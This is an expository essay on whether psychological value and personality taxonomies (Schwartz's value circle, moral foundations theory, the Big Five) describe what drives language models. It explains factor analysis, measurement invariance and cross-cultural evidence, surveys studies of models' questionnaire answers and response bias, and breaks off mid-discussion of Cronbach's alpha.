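# Do human value taxonomies describe what drives AI models?

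## What are human value taxonomies, and what would it mean for one to fit a machine?

A value taxonomy sorts human values, moral concerns or personality traits into a few categories and describes how the categories relate. Psychologists build these taxonomies from questionnaires. The best known are Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values on a circle; moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgement into five or six basic concerns such as care and loyalty; and the Big Five, which describes personality along five broad dimensions.

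Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each starts as a base model, trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Post-training, which often uses worked examples and human feedback, then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many studies that score these assistants on personality, values and morality.

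Any model that can pick an option from a list will produce ten value scores, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the ten values. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The display may show a number, but a zero would not mean the robot had died. To judge whether the human categories match anything that produces a model's behaviour, it helps to know what those categories are and how psychologists arrived at them.

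### Schwartz's values and their circle

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. A value such as obedience can be at stake at work, at school or among strangers, whereas an opinion about rising prices applies only to that issue. He derived his ten values from three requirements of human life that he considers universal: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with others and keeping groups alive.

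*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* presents the 21-item questionnaire that Schwartz designed for the European Social Survey. Each item is a two-sentence portrait of a person, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. The table gives a fragment of one portrait for each value, in the order of the circle, so the first and last values are also neighbours.

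| Value | What the person is after | From a portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | "people should care for nature" |
| Benevolence | Welfare of those close by | "help the people around him" |
| Tradition | Keeping inherited customs | "Tradition is important to him" |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | "people should do what they're told" |
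| Security | Safety and stability | "live in secure surroundings" |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | "important to him to be rich" |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | "Being very successful" |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | "Having a good time" |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | "likes to take risks" |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | "make his own decisions" |

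The order is based on an argument about which values conflict and which support each other. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence sit far apart. Achievement and power are adjacent because pursuing success and pursuing authority support each other. Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

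*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same circle into nineteen values. It split self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and universalism into concern for justice, for nature and for people unlike oneself. It also added two values, face and humility, on borders between the original ones. The paper treats the lists of ten and nineteen as compatible because it describes the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, and it repeats Schwartz's early remark that his division of the circle was "arbitrary".

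### The moral foundations

Moral foundations theory began in 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph asked why moral codes differ so much between cultures and still overlap. They proposed a few intuitive concerns that every culture can build on: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the evolutionary origin the theory proposes for each. Care grew out of protecting one's children, fairness out of the benefits of two-way partnerships, loyalty out of holding a coalition together, authority out of living in hierarchies, and purity out of avoiding infectious disease. The triggers have since widened, so that a cartoon character can evoke care and a broken vending machine can make people feel cheated.

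The original questionnaire, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), has 30 scored items in two formats. Respondents first rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" (care) are to their judgements of right and wrong. Then they agree or disagree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Two extra items, including one about whether somebody was good at maths, catch people who are not paying attention. Scores run from 0 to 30 per foundation, and politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity.

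*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality, bringing the total to six. Equality is the concern that people get the same ("Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income"). Proportionality is the concern that they get what they earned ("I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money"). A person can want both merit rewarded and inequality reduced, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. The theory's founders never insisted on a fixed number of foundations. They keep a list of criteria that a candidate foundation has to meet, such as appearing across many cultures.

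### The Big Five

The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety, low mood and volatile feelings). According to the systematic review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, they have two origins. One is the "lexical hypothesis", which led researchers to search the vocabulary of many languages for the basic ways in which individuals differ. The other is the statistical analysis of existing personality questionnaires. The traits are not based on a theory of human needs.

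Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, describe how one widely used test was built from trait words. Expert judges picked the items on a 300-item checklist that belonged to one of the Big Five traits. Analyses of how observers rated other people narrowed the selection to about 100 adjectives, and the test's developers expanded the most typical ones into short phrases. The current version has 60 such phrases, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* page, part of an online library of survey measures, lists them all. Extraversion items include "Is outgoing, sociable" and, scored in reverse, "Tends to be quiet". Neuroticism items include "Worries a lot" and, scored in reverse, "Is relaxed, handles stress well".

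The reversed items guard against yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with every statement. They also make averages a misleading basis for comparison. If a respondent ticks 4 on every line, the ordinary items contribute 4, the reversed ones contribute 2, and every trait comes out at exactly 3. Human averages in one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite run from 2.89 to 3.66, so a respondent that never read the questions would have averages within the human range. Evidence for a taxonomy therefore has to come from how the answers correlate with one another.

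### From answers to dimensions

The usual method is factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. In its simplest form, the answer to item *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ξ is the respondent's level on the factor, α<sub>i</sub> is a baseline for the item, ε<sub>i</sub> is noise, and λ<sub>i</sub>, the loading, shows how strongly the item reflects the factor.

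Here is a small case with four Big Five items and made-up correlations. Imagine that a thousand people have answered.

| | Outgoing | Talkative | Tidy | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 1 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Talkative | 0.64 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Tidy | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Systematic | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1 |

One factor cannot explain the correlations among all four items. If it did, each correlation would be the product of two loadings. Multiplying outgoing–talkative by tidy–systematic would then give the same result as multiplying outgoing–tidy by talkative–systematic, because both products contain the same four loadings. The results are actually 0.31 and 0.02. Two factors reproduce the table exactly. Outgoing and talkative load 0.8 on the first (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), tidy and systematic load 0.7 on the second (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the factors correlate at 0.25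 (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.14). The arithmetic only groups the items, so a psychologist then reads them and names the factors extraversion and conscientiousness.

With 60 items there are 1,770 correlations, and the factors won't fit them all exactly. Researchers either use a computer to search for factors in the data (exploratory analysis) or specify in advance which factor each item belongs to and check how far the data depart from that assignment (confirmatory analysis).

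If a few hundred language models answered the same four items and every pair of items correlated at 0.6 (again, an invented number), a single factor with loadings of about 0.77 would account for all the correlations. Each model would still receive separate scores for extraversion and conscientiousness, but both would be noisy measures of the same thing, perhaps a readiness to describe oneself favourably.

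Even in people, factors are derived from correlations across respondents, so they describe how people differ from one another. They do not show that any individual extravert has an internal mechanism that produces extraversion. Schwartz's theory goes further in describing individuals, because the conflicts that order values around its circle are ones a single person faces when deciding what to do.

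### What a circle predicts

Factors are awkward for a continuum, so Schwartz mostly relies on multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that more positively correlated ones lie closer together. If the ten values were equally spaced around a perfect circle on this map, and nothing else affected the answers, the correlation between two values would be the cosine of the angle between them: 0.81 for neighbours, then 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, and −1 for opposites.

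Real answers are noisier and the spacing is uneven, but the wave is still visible. In a study Schwartz reports, Israeli students filled in both the portraits and his older survey, in which people rate a long list of values directly. These are the correlations of two portrait scores with all ten scores from the older survey.

| Value in the older survey | Power (portraits) | Stimulation (portraits) |
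|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Security | 0.09 | −0.35 |
| Conformity | 0.05 | −0.42 |
| Tradition | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Benevolence | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Universalism | −0.43 | −0.16 |
| Self-direction | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Stimulation | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Hedonism | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Achievement | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Power is positively associated with achievement and negatively with universalism. Stimulation is positively associated with hedonism and self-direction and negatively with conformity. The fit is not perfect, because power's association with security, its other neighbour, is only 0.09.

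The negative correlations alone prove little. Some people rate everything as important, so Schwartz measures each answer relative to the person's average. These adjusted scores sum to roughly zero, which forces some of them to correlate negatively whoever answers. With ten values and random answers, the average correlation would be about −0.11. The test of the theory is therefore whether the correlations rise and fall in the order it predicts. There are 181,440 ways to order ten values around a circle, and Schwartz counts how many swaps of adjacent values it takes to turn the observed order into the predicted one. Needing fewer than five swaps is better than chance at the 1 per cent level.

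### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. When students in Israel answered the portraits twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between their two sets of answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, depending on the value. Psychologists also check whether the items in a scale agree with each other, though low agreement can result from a deliberate choice. Schwartz chose dissimilar items for each value to cover its whole meaning, which lowered the agreement between them.

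Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are reliable without being valid. One way to check a questionnaire's validity is to look for consequences outside it. In Schwartz's student data, for instance, economics students put more weight on power than humanities students (3.54 against 2.66).

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations. Sühr and colleagues use the standard formal definition, which requires that among respondents with the same true level ξ, the distribution of answers does not depend on their group. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a person and a model can have the same level of neuroticism. If post-training has taught the model to present itself as calm, it will choose a lower number than the person on the item "Worries a lot". The baseline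 α has then shifted, and comparing the average scores of people and models is meaningless. The loadings, which measure how strongly answers vary with the trait, might still be equal. Researchers call this weaker condition metric invariance, and under it the item still tracks the trait among models. If the loadings differ too, either the test is flawed for one of the groups or the trait itself is different in that group.

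Invariance between a person and a language model is a demanding requirement, because many of the items assume a human life, with a country to defend, parents to obey and a raise to hope for.

### Joints, causes and four tests

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates advises dividing a subject at its natural joints, not hacking through it like a bad butcher. Philosophers of science discuss such divisions as natural kinds. On one influential account, which goes back to Richard Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because of a common cause. Gold's colour, density and melting point all depend on its atomic structure, so someone who recognises gold by one of them can count on the others. Jade is the standard example of a name that doesn't pick out a single kind. It covers two different minerals, and what a chemist learns about one need not hold for the other.

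The three taxonomies differ in how sharply they claim to separate their categories. The Big Five claim the least. Soto and John quote the view that each of the five is "a collection of many things that have something in common". Schwartz claims that values have an order and that some oppose others, but he leaves the boundaries between them open. Moral foundations theory claims the most, because it gives each foundation its own evolved mechanism. Schwartz's theory does not require people to have ten sharply separate values, so it would be unfair to require them of a machine. The causes also cannot be the same, because a language model has no children to protect and no infections to avoid. If purity turns out to be a unit in a model too, something else must hold it together, most plausibly the human text from which the model learned.

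A machine motivation is whatever in a model steers its choices in a consistent direction across situations. Suppose an assistant softens its criticism of a user's code, poem and business plan. Whatever steers it towards sparing the user is a motivation, whether or not the assistant has any subjective experience. Ye and colleagues similarly define traits in models as systematic patterns of response, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them. A motivation is more than a pattern, because it is what produces the consistent choices. A model that describes itself as adventurous on every questionnaire but never takes a risk has the pattern of answers without the motivation.

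Four tests follow, in increasing order of strength.

The weakest kind of fit is recurrence, which means that models' answers group the way people's answers do. What recurrence shows depends on who counts as a respondent. Researchers can compare many different models, or give one model many persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a described person. With persona prompts, a perfect value circle may show only that the model has learned how people's values go together.

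The scores should also be stable under changes that ought not to matter, such as rewording an item or reordering the options. If a model scores highest on security when "very much like me" is listed first and highest on novelty when it is listed last, the order of the options is determining its scores.

A stable pattern of scores may have no connection to behaviour, so the scores should also predict behaviour outside the questionnaire. This test is demanding for the circle, because Schwartz predicts a whole profile of correlations. Any outside behaviour should correlate most strongly with one value and progressively less with the others in both directions around the circle. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, appetite for change correlated at 0.37 with stimulation, 0.26 with hedonism, 0.17 with self-direction and −0.31 with security. A model's readiness to try an unproven method on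 a programming task should show a similar profile across its value scores.

The most demanding test is to change one value or trait in a model, by further training or by altering its internal activity, and see whether the others change as the theory predicts. In Schwartz's theory, strengthening power should raise achievement and lower universalism. If the Big Five fit, making a model more talkative should also increase the rest of extraversion, while the other four traits shift much less. If moral foundations theory fits, strengthening loyalty should affect authority and purity more than care, because the theory groups loyalty, authority and purity as concerns that bind people into communities.

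This is the only one of the four tests that bears directly on causes, but its results can have another explanation. A model that has learned to play a power-hungry character may fill in the rest of the character from what it has read about such people, so changes in how it describes itself are weak evidence. Changes in its behavior are much stronger evidence if the training never touched on the other values.

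## How well do these taxonomies fit people, and why might they carry over to models?

Human answers don't fully fit the taxonomies either. Values appear in the wrong order, factors merge, and scores predict behaviour only weakly. A fair test of a language model has to allow about as much misfit as people show.

### The value circle across countries

Schwartz published his first large test, with data from 20 countries, in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) covered 97 samples from 44 countries. The 25,863 respondents, mostly schoolteachers and university students, rated how important each of 56 single values, such as "wealth" and "a varied life", was as a guiding principle in their lives. For each sample, Schwartz mapped the correlations between the ratings and checked whether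 the items for each of his ten values occupied a separate region of the map.

All ten values had their own region in 29 per cent of samples. In another 39 per cent, eight had their own region and two blended together. The blends mostly joined neighbours on the circle, as one would expect if values form a continuum. The axis from openness to conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence in 94. The exact order of the values was less consistent. Only ten samples matched the expected order perfectly, and the median sample needed 1.7 swaps of adjacent values to match it. Schwartz concluded that the precise order is not universal.

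The method could reject a proposed value. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh value but left it out because it formed a region in only 42 per cent of samples, even under a relaxed criterion.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the nineteen-value version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. On a map that pools all the groups, the nineteen values fall in exactly the predicted order. To see how closely each group follows the pooled map, Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated the group's own map to line up with it and calculated Tucker's congruence coefficient:

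φ = Σx<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> / √(Σx<sub>i</sub>² · Σy<sub>i</sub>²)

Here x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the positions of item *i* on the same axis of the two maps or, in factor analysis, its loadings on the two factors. A result of 1 means the patterns are identical apart from scale. Researchers usually accept 0.90 or 0.95 as a match and treat anything below 0.85 as a mismatch. On the horizontal axis, the mean was 0.964 and all 49 groups passed 0.90. On the vertical axis, the mean was 0.930 and 40 groups passed 0.90, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85.

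A threshold of 0.90 is less demanding than it looks when all the loadings are positive. For example, loadings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on one factor and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on another give a coefficient of 0.93, even though one factor weights the items equally and the other weights the last item three times as heavily as the first item.

The self-enhancement values fitted worst. A model that separates achievement, power over people and power through wealth met all the standards of fit in only 22 of the 49 groups, and it fitted worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who live with scarcity draw fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest. The loadings were similar enough across groups for most values, but the baselines were not, so comparisons of two countries' average scores are unreliable.

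In the typical group, people rated benevolence highest and power lowest. An assistant with the same ranking has an ordinary human profile, so the ranking alone is not evidence that post-training gave it unusual values.

Mapping methods may also make the theory seem to fit better than it does. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, cite evidence that multidimensional scaling is biased towards showing a circle. They fitted a stricter mathematical model to 318 correlation tables covering 251,239 people. In this model, the correlation between two values must fall as the angle between them grows to 180 degrees and then rise again. The tables differed too much to pool, so the researchers first sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns.

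Three clusters, containing just under half of the tables, fitted the circle well. In two others, the values formed two groups, one combining openness and self-enhancement and the other combining conservation and self-transcendence. One of these clusters consisted mostly of Eastern European respondents to the European Social Survey, so even a large, careful survey doesn't guarantee a circle. In another cluster, all the values correlated strongly, with even the most opposed correlating at 0.62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that respondents tended to rate everything high or everything low.

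Even in the three good clusters, the lowest correlations between opposite values ranged from −0.20 to 0.04, far from the −1 of a perfect circle. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) shows that subtracting each person's average rating makes the pattern more circular. A language model whose raw ratings of power and universalism are unrelated therefore fits the circle about as well as people do, and a researcher can get a more circular pattern from the same answers by making this adjustment.

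### Moral foundations and the Big Five outside the West

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has weaker support. Atari and colleagues review studies from several countries in which five factors fitted the answers better than one or two, but the fit was always well below the usual thresholds. In most non-Western populations, answers to the care items correlated weakly with one another, as did answers to the fairness items.

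They also cite a test of the 20-item short form on students in 27 countries. The five-factor model failed in all nine countries where the researchers first tried it, with an estimated correlation above 1 between at least two of the foundations. Such a correlation is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the answers can support. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reaches the opposite conclusion using data from the short form in 30 societies. But it also finds that the items' loadings differ between Western and non-Western cultures, so the questions do not measure the foundations in the same way everywhere.

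The revised questionnaire, with its six foundations, did better. Atari and colleagues tested it on 3,902 people in 19 populations and report good reliability and validity. The connections between foundations still varied across cultures, and a foundation central in one could be peripheral in another, so there may be no single human arrangement of the foundations for a model to reproduce.

The clearest counterexample to the Big Five comes from the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, gave a translated 44-item inventory to 632 Tsimane adults, about a quarter of whom could read. They had to reword some items because the language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm". They found two broad dimensions, prosociality and industriousness, instead of the five factors. The five-factor model fit no better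 when another 430 adults rated their spouses. It also fit no better among people who had attended school or spoke Spanish, which is evidence against unfamiliarity with tests as the explanation.

The problem extends well beyond one small society. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, analysed face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that common personality questions generally failed to measure the intended traits. The same kinds of question worked much better in internet surveys, whose respondents chose to take part. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure comes from people's personalities and how much from the interview. The better internet results also give a reason to expect the Big Five in language models, because people who write online wrote much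 of the training text.

### How strongly scores predict behaviour

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared questionnaire scores with what people did in particular situations. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.30. At a correlation of 0.30, someone who scores above the median on a trait has about a 60 per cent chance of being above the median on the behaviour.

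Later meta-analyses give similar figures. *Effect Size Guidelines for Individual Differences Researchers* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2016) compiles 708 correlations from meta-analyses of many kinds of differences between people. The median was 0.19, and only a quarter were above 0.29.

Mischel's ceiling applies to single acts. In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein showed that correlations rise when researchers average behaviour over many occasions, because the accidents of each occasion cancel out. Suppose a sociability score correlates at 0.30 with how much a person talks on any one day, and talkativeness on one day correlates at 0.20 with talkativeness on another. The score's correlation with average talkativeness over *k* days is then

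0.30√k / √(1 + 0.20(k − 1))

which comes to 0.57 for ten days. Researchers can run a model through hundreds of tasks in an afternoon, so they should compare its correlations with human ones that average over a similar number of acts. A model that reaches 0.30 only after hundreds of tasks is doing worse than people.

Some values predict behaviour much better than others. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they did things that express each value, as rated by themselves or by people who knew them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly associated with matching behaviour, while benevolence, achievement, conformity and security were only weakly associated with it. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the difference, since nearly everyone helps a friend move house, whether or not they rank benevolence highly.

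Post-training works like a very strong norm. If developers train every assistant to be helpful, differences in benevolence scores will predict little about helpfulness, even if benevolence partly drives each assistant's behaviour. Value scores are more likely to predict behaviours that training leaves open, such as whether an agent tries an unusual method when a standard one would do.

### Between people and within one person

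A pattern found across people can reverse within each person. In an invented example, Ana types 40 words a minute with six errors a page, Ben types 60 with four, and Chloe types 80 with two. The faster typists make fewer errors, but each of the three makes three more errors a page when typing 10 words a minute faster than usual. Someone who knew only the comparison between typists would advise Ana to speed up, which would increase her errors.

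*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) applies this point to factors such as extraversion. Even if five dimensions describe how a population varies, there may not be five mechanisms at work in Ana.

Peter Molenaar (2004), in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*, argues that the structure found across people is guaranteed to match the structure within each person only if everyone follows the same process, and that process keeps the same average and pattern of fluctuation over time. Physicists call such a process ergodic. People learn, age and differ in how they react, so psychologists can't assume this condition holds without following individuals over time to check.

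This check matters more for the value circle than for the Big Five, because Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts within a single person. In *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2015) examined samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. Their method places each person at a point on the value map and predicts lower ratings for values farther from that point. Someone placed beside stimulation should rate hedonism and self-direction high and security low. They found that the model represents most individuals well. This is good evidence that the circle describes one person's priorities at one moment, but it doesn't show whether raising one value in that person would lower the opposite one.

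A comparison of fifty language models has the typists' problem. If larger models describe themselves as both more conscientious and less neurotic, the two traits will correlate across models because of size, even if they aren't connected within any one model. Unlike psychologists studying people, though, researchers can alter one tendency in a copy of the model.

Whether changing one part of a trait changes the others depends on what a trait is. In factor analysis, a hidden cause such as extraversion produces both a liking for parties and talkativeness. Changing one of these symptoms does not change the other, just as cooling a thermometer does not cool the room. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, propose that there may be no hidden cause, and that a trait is a network of habits, feelings and thoughts that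 affect one another directly. Someone who likes people goes to parties, gets better at conversation and comes to like parties more. On this account, teaching such a person to enjoy parties should also make them more talkative.

Both accounts can produce the same correlations across people, so a questionnaire alone may not tell them apart. The difference matters when researchers train a model on one narrow behaviour. If related behaviours change too, the training either reached a common cause or changed one part of a network, and that change spread. If nothing else changes, the behaviours may have had little connection in that model, or the training may have changed only an outward sign of the trait.

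### Why the human structure might carry over

Human value taxonomies might carry over to models because base models train on text that people wrote. People who prize tradition tend to write differently about marriage, food and foreigners from people who prize novelty. A model can better predict how a text continues if it learns which goals and opinions go together. With enough text, it could learn something close to the value circle, even if the text included no values questionnaires.

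The structure also appears in the meanings of words. When people in Britain and Brazil sorted values by similarity of meaning, without rating their own priorities, the results broadly resembled Schwartz's circle. The Big Five are even more closely connected to language, since they came partly from words for personality traits.

Post-training then gives the model an assistant's character. If it does so largely by selecting from characters that the base model can already imitate (the persona selection model), the assistant should also have traits that nobody set out to train. For example, training for patience may also make the assistant tidy, because the base model learned from text about many patient and careful people.

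The step in this argument from what a model knows to what drives its behaviour needs more support. A novelist who can write a convincing miser knows which traits belong together, but may still be generous. For the taxonomy to carry over in the stronger sense, the model's knowledge of the value circle must organise its choices when it acts as the assistant.

### Why it might not

In 1994, Schwartz traced each of his ten values to requirements of human life. The table groups the values by those requirements.

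| Requirements | Values |
|---|---|
| Bodily needs only | Hedonism, stimulation |
| Group survival only | Tradition |
| Bodily needs and coordination with others | Self-direction |
| Bodily needs and group survival | Universalism |
| Coordination and group survival | Power, achievement, conformity |
| All three | Benevolence, security |

A language model has no body and belongs to no group that must feed and defend itself. It comes closest to sharing the need for coordination, since an assistant has to work with users and sometimes with other agents. If values depend on the needs that gave rise to them in people, hedonism and stimulation should be the values least present in a model.

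Models may also lack some of the conflicts that order Schwartz's circle of values. Schwartz sets achievement against benevolence, but an assistant succeeds largely by helping. Limited time forces a person with one free evening to choose between finishing a report and helping a friend in trouble, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Other conflicts could remain, such as the one between conformity and self-direction, because an assistant cannot both follow an instruction to the letter and replace it with its own judgement.

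The needs explain why the circle arose in people and why it persists, but they do not rule out a machine learning it from people. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky describe values as cognitive representations of the three requirements. A learner can copy a representation without having the need behind it. Schwartz also says that people acquire values partly through socialization. A child who has never been short of money may learn from grandparents to value thrift.

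As I read the theory's logic, post-training is the more serious obstacle because it rewards whatever suits an assistant, whether or not that preserves human trade-offs.

It can push honesty, caution and politeness up together in every assistant, so that answers fall along a single line from approved to disapproved.

Post-training also narrows the differences between assistants, which weakens correlations between values even where the structure is intact. Suppose two values correlate at 0.50 across a varied set of models, and post-training halves the spread of scores on one of those values. If the underlying relationship is unchanged, the standard correction for restricted range puts the new correlation at about 0.28. Weak correlations among commercial assistants are therefore poor evidence that the taxonomies don't carry over to models, unless researchers also check how much the assistants'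 scores vary.

### What each side predicts

The two positions disagree most about assistants that answer and act as themselves.

| Test | If the human structure carries over | If human needs sustain it, or post-training replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| One model plays many people | Values form a circle | Values form a circle, because the model knows how people's values go together |
| Many assistants answer as themselves | Correlations are weaker than in people but keep the predicted order | One factor of approved answers dominates, and achievement sits close to benevolence |
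| Value scores and choices on tasks | Correlations peak at the matching value and fall off around the circle | Human value scores predict little, and dimensions specific to the assistant's job predict more |
| Researchers strengthen one value | Neighbouring values rise and opposite ones fall | Changes follow what post-training rewarded together |

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is more informative than studying role-play. If the base model's characters show the human pattern of values and the assistant's own choices do not, then the model learned that structure from its training text and post-training displaced it.

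## Do the Big Five reappear in models' questionnaire answers?

The five traits appear when a capable model answers the questionnaire in the role of many different people. When many models answer as themselves, they differ mainly in how they use the answer scale, and the five traits are hard to find. Much of the conflict between published results comes from whether the respondents are one model's personas or many models answering as themselves.

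### Who counts as a respondent?

Factor analysis needs a population whose members give different answers. With language models, researchers can build that population in several ways.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What five factors would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, each answering as itself | Training data, size, post-training | Models differ from each other along the human dimensions | Few models, many of them close relatives |
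| Repeated runs of one model | Chance in choosing words | One model's fluctuations follow the human pattern | Often almost no variation |
| One model under many persona prompts | The descriptions in the prompts | The model knows how human traits go together | Little information about the model without a persona |

Repeated runs of one model have worked badly as a substitute for many participants. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 60-item BFI-2 without personas. Most items got the same answer every time, even when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a thousand runs of one model share the same parameters, so counting them as a thousand participants makes the results look far more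 precise than they are.

Comparing different models is the closest equivalent to comparing people, but it is unclear what the population is. Sühr and colleagues point out in a position paper that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which share a few base models. Models with the same base are probably similar, so a sample of fifty of them provides less evidence than a sample of fifty unrelated models.

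Researchers can use persona prompts to produce as much variation as they want, but the model's own usual trait levels then don't affect the correlations. Suppose a model's agreeableness score under a given persona is *d* + *p*, where *d* is the model's usual level and *p* is the shift that the persona causes. Correlations depend on how scores vary around their average, so *d* drops out because it is the same under every persona. A model with a usual level of 3.5 and another with 2.5 could therefore produce exactly the same factors. In real models, the shift may also depend on the model's own tendencies. For example, a model may play kind characters more convincingly than rude ones, but the correlations alone can't separate that tendency from the effect of the personas.

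### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Take two neuroticism items, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait in such answers from response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. If *F* is the average answer to ordinary items and *R* the average answer to reversed ones, then on a scale from 1 to 5

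trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

Here are four invented respondents.

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average, tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Anxious, tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Average, tends to disagree | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

With only the first item, the first two respondents would look equally anxious.

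Sühr and colleagues looked for this bias with a 50-item Big Five test that more than a million people had taken online. They scored each trait once from the ordinary items and once from the reversed items, after flipping the reversed answers. For people, the two scores were about the same on average. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the ordinary items gave scores 1.5 points higher, which corresponds to a bias of 0.75 in the formula above. GPT-4's gap was 0.6 points, which was larger than the gap for 89 per cent of people but not statistically significant.

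Those models date from 2023. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Grok 4.2, with each model answering as itself. They then correlated *F* with *R* across the models. The correlation is negative if the models differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models |
|---|---|---|
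| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 |

Under their model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation in the table. This gives 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for language models. Five language models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stay positive without them. Leaving out the reversed items that contain a negation also barely changes the result, so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain it.

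These percentages compare bias with differences in the trait, so they would also be high if post-training had left assistants with nearly the same trait levels. Measured on its own, the bias of the ten proprietary models was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. One person's answers also contain random noise, which can look like bias. When Meyer and colleagues averaged over people to remove this noise, even the proprietary models were more biased than people.

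The cause is unclear. Sühr and colleagues suggested that human raters reward agreement during post-training. The newer data count against a simple version of this explanation, because some models tend to agree while others tend to disagree.

### Why a consistent test can mislead

Response bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. The usual measure of whether the items in a scale agree is Cronbach's alpha, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

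α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

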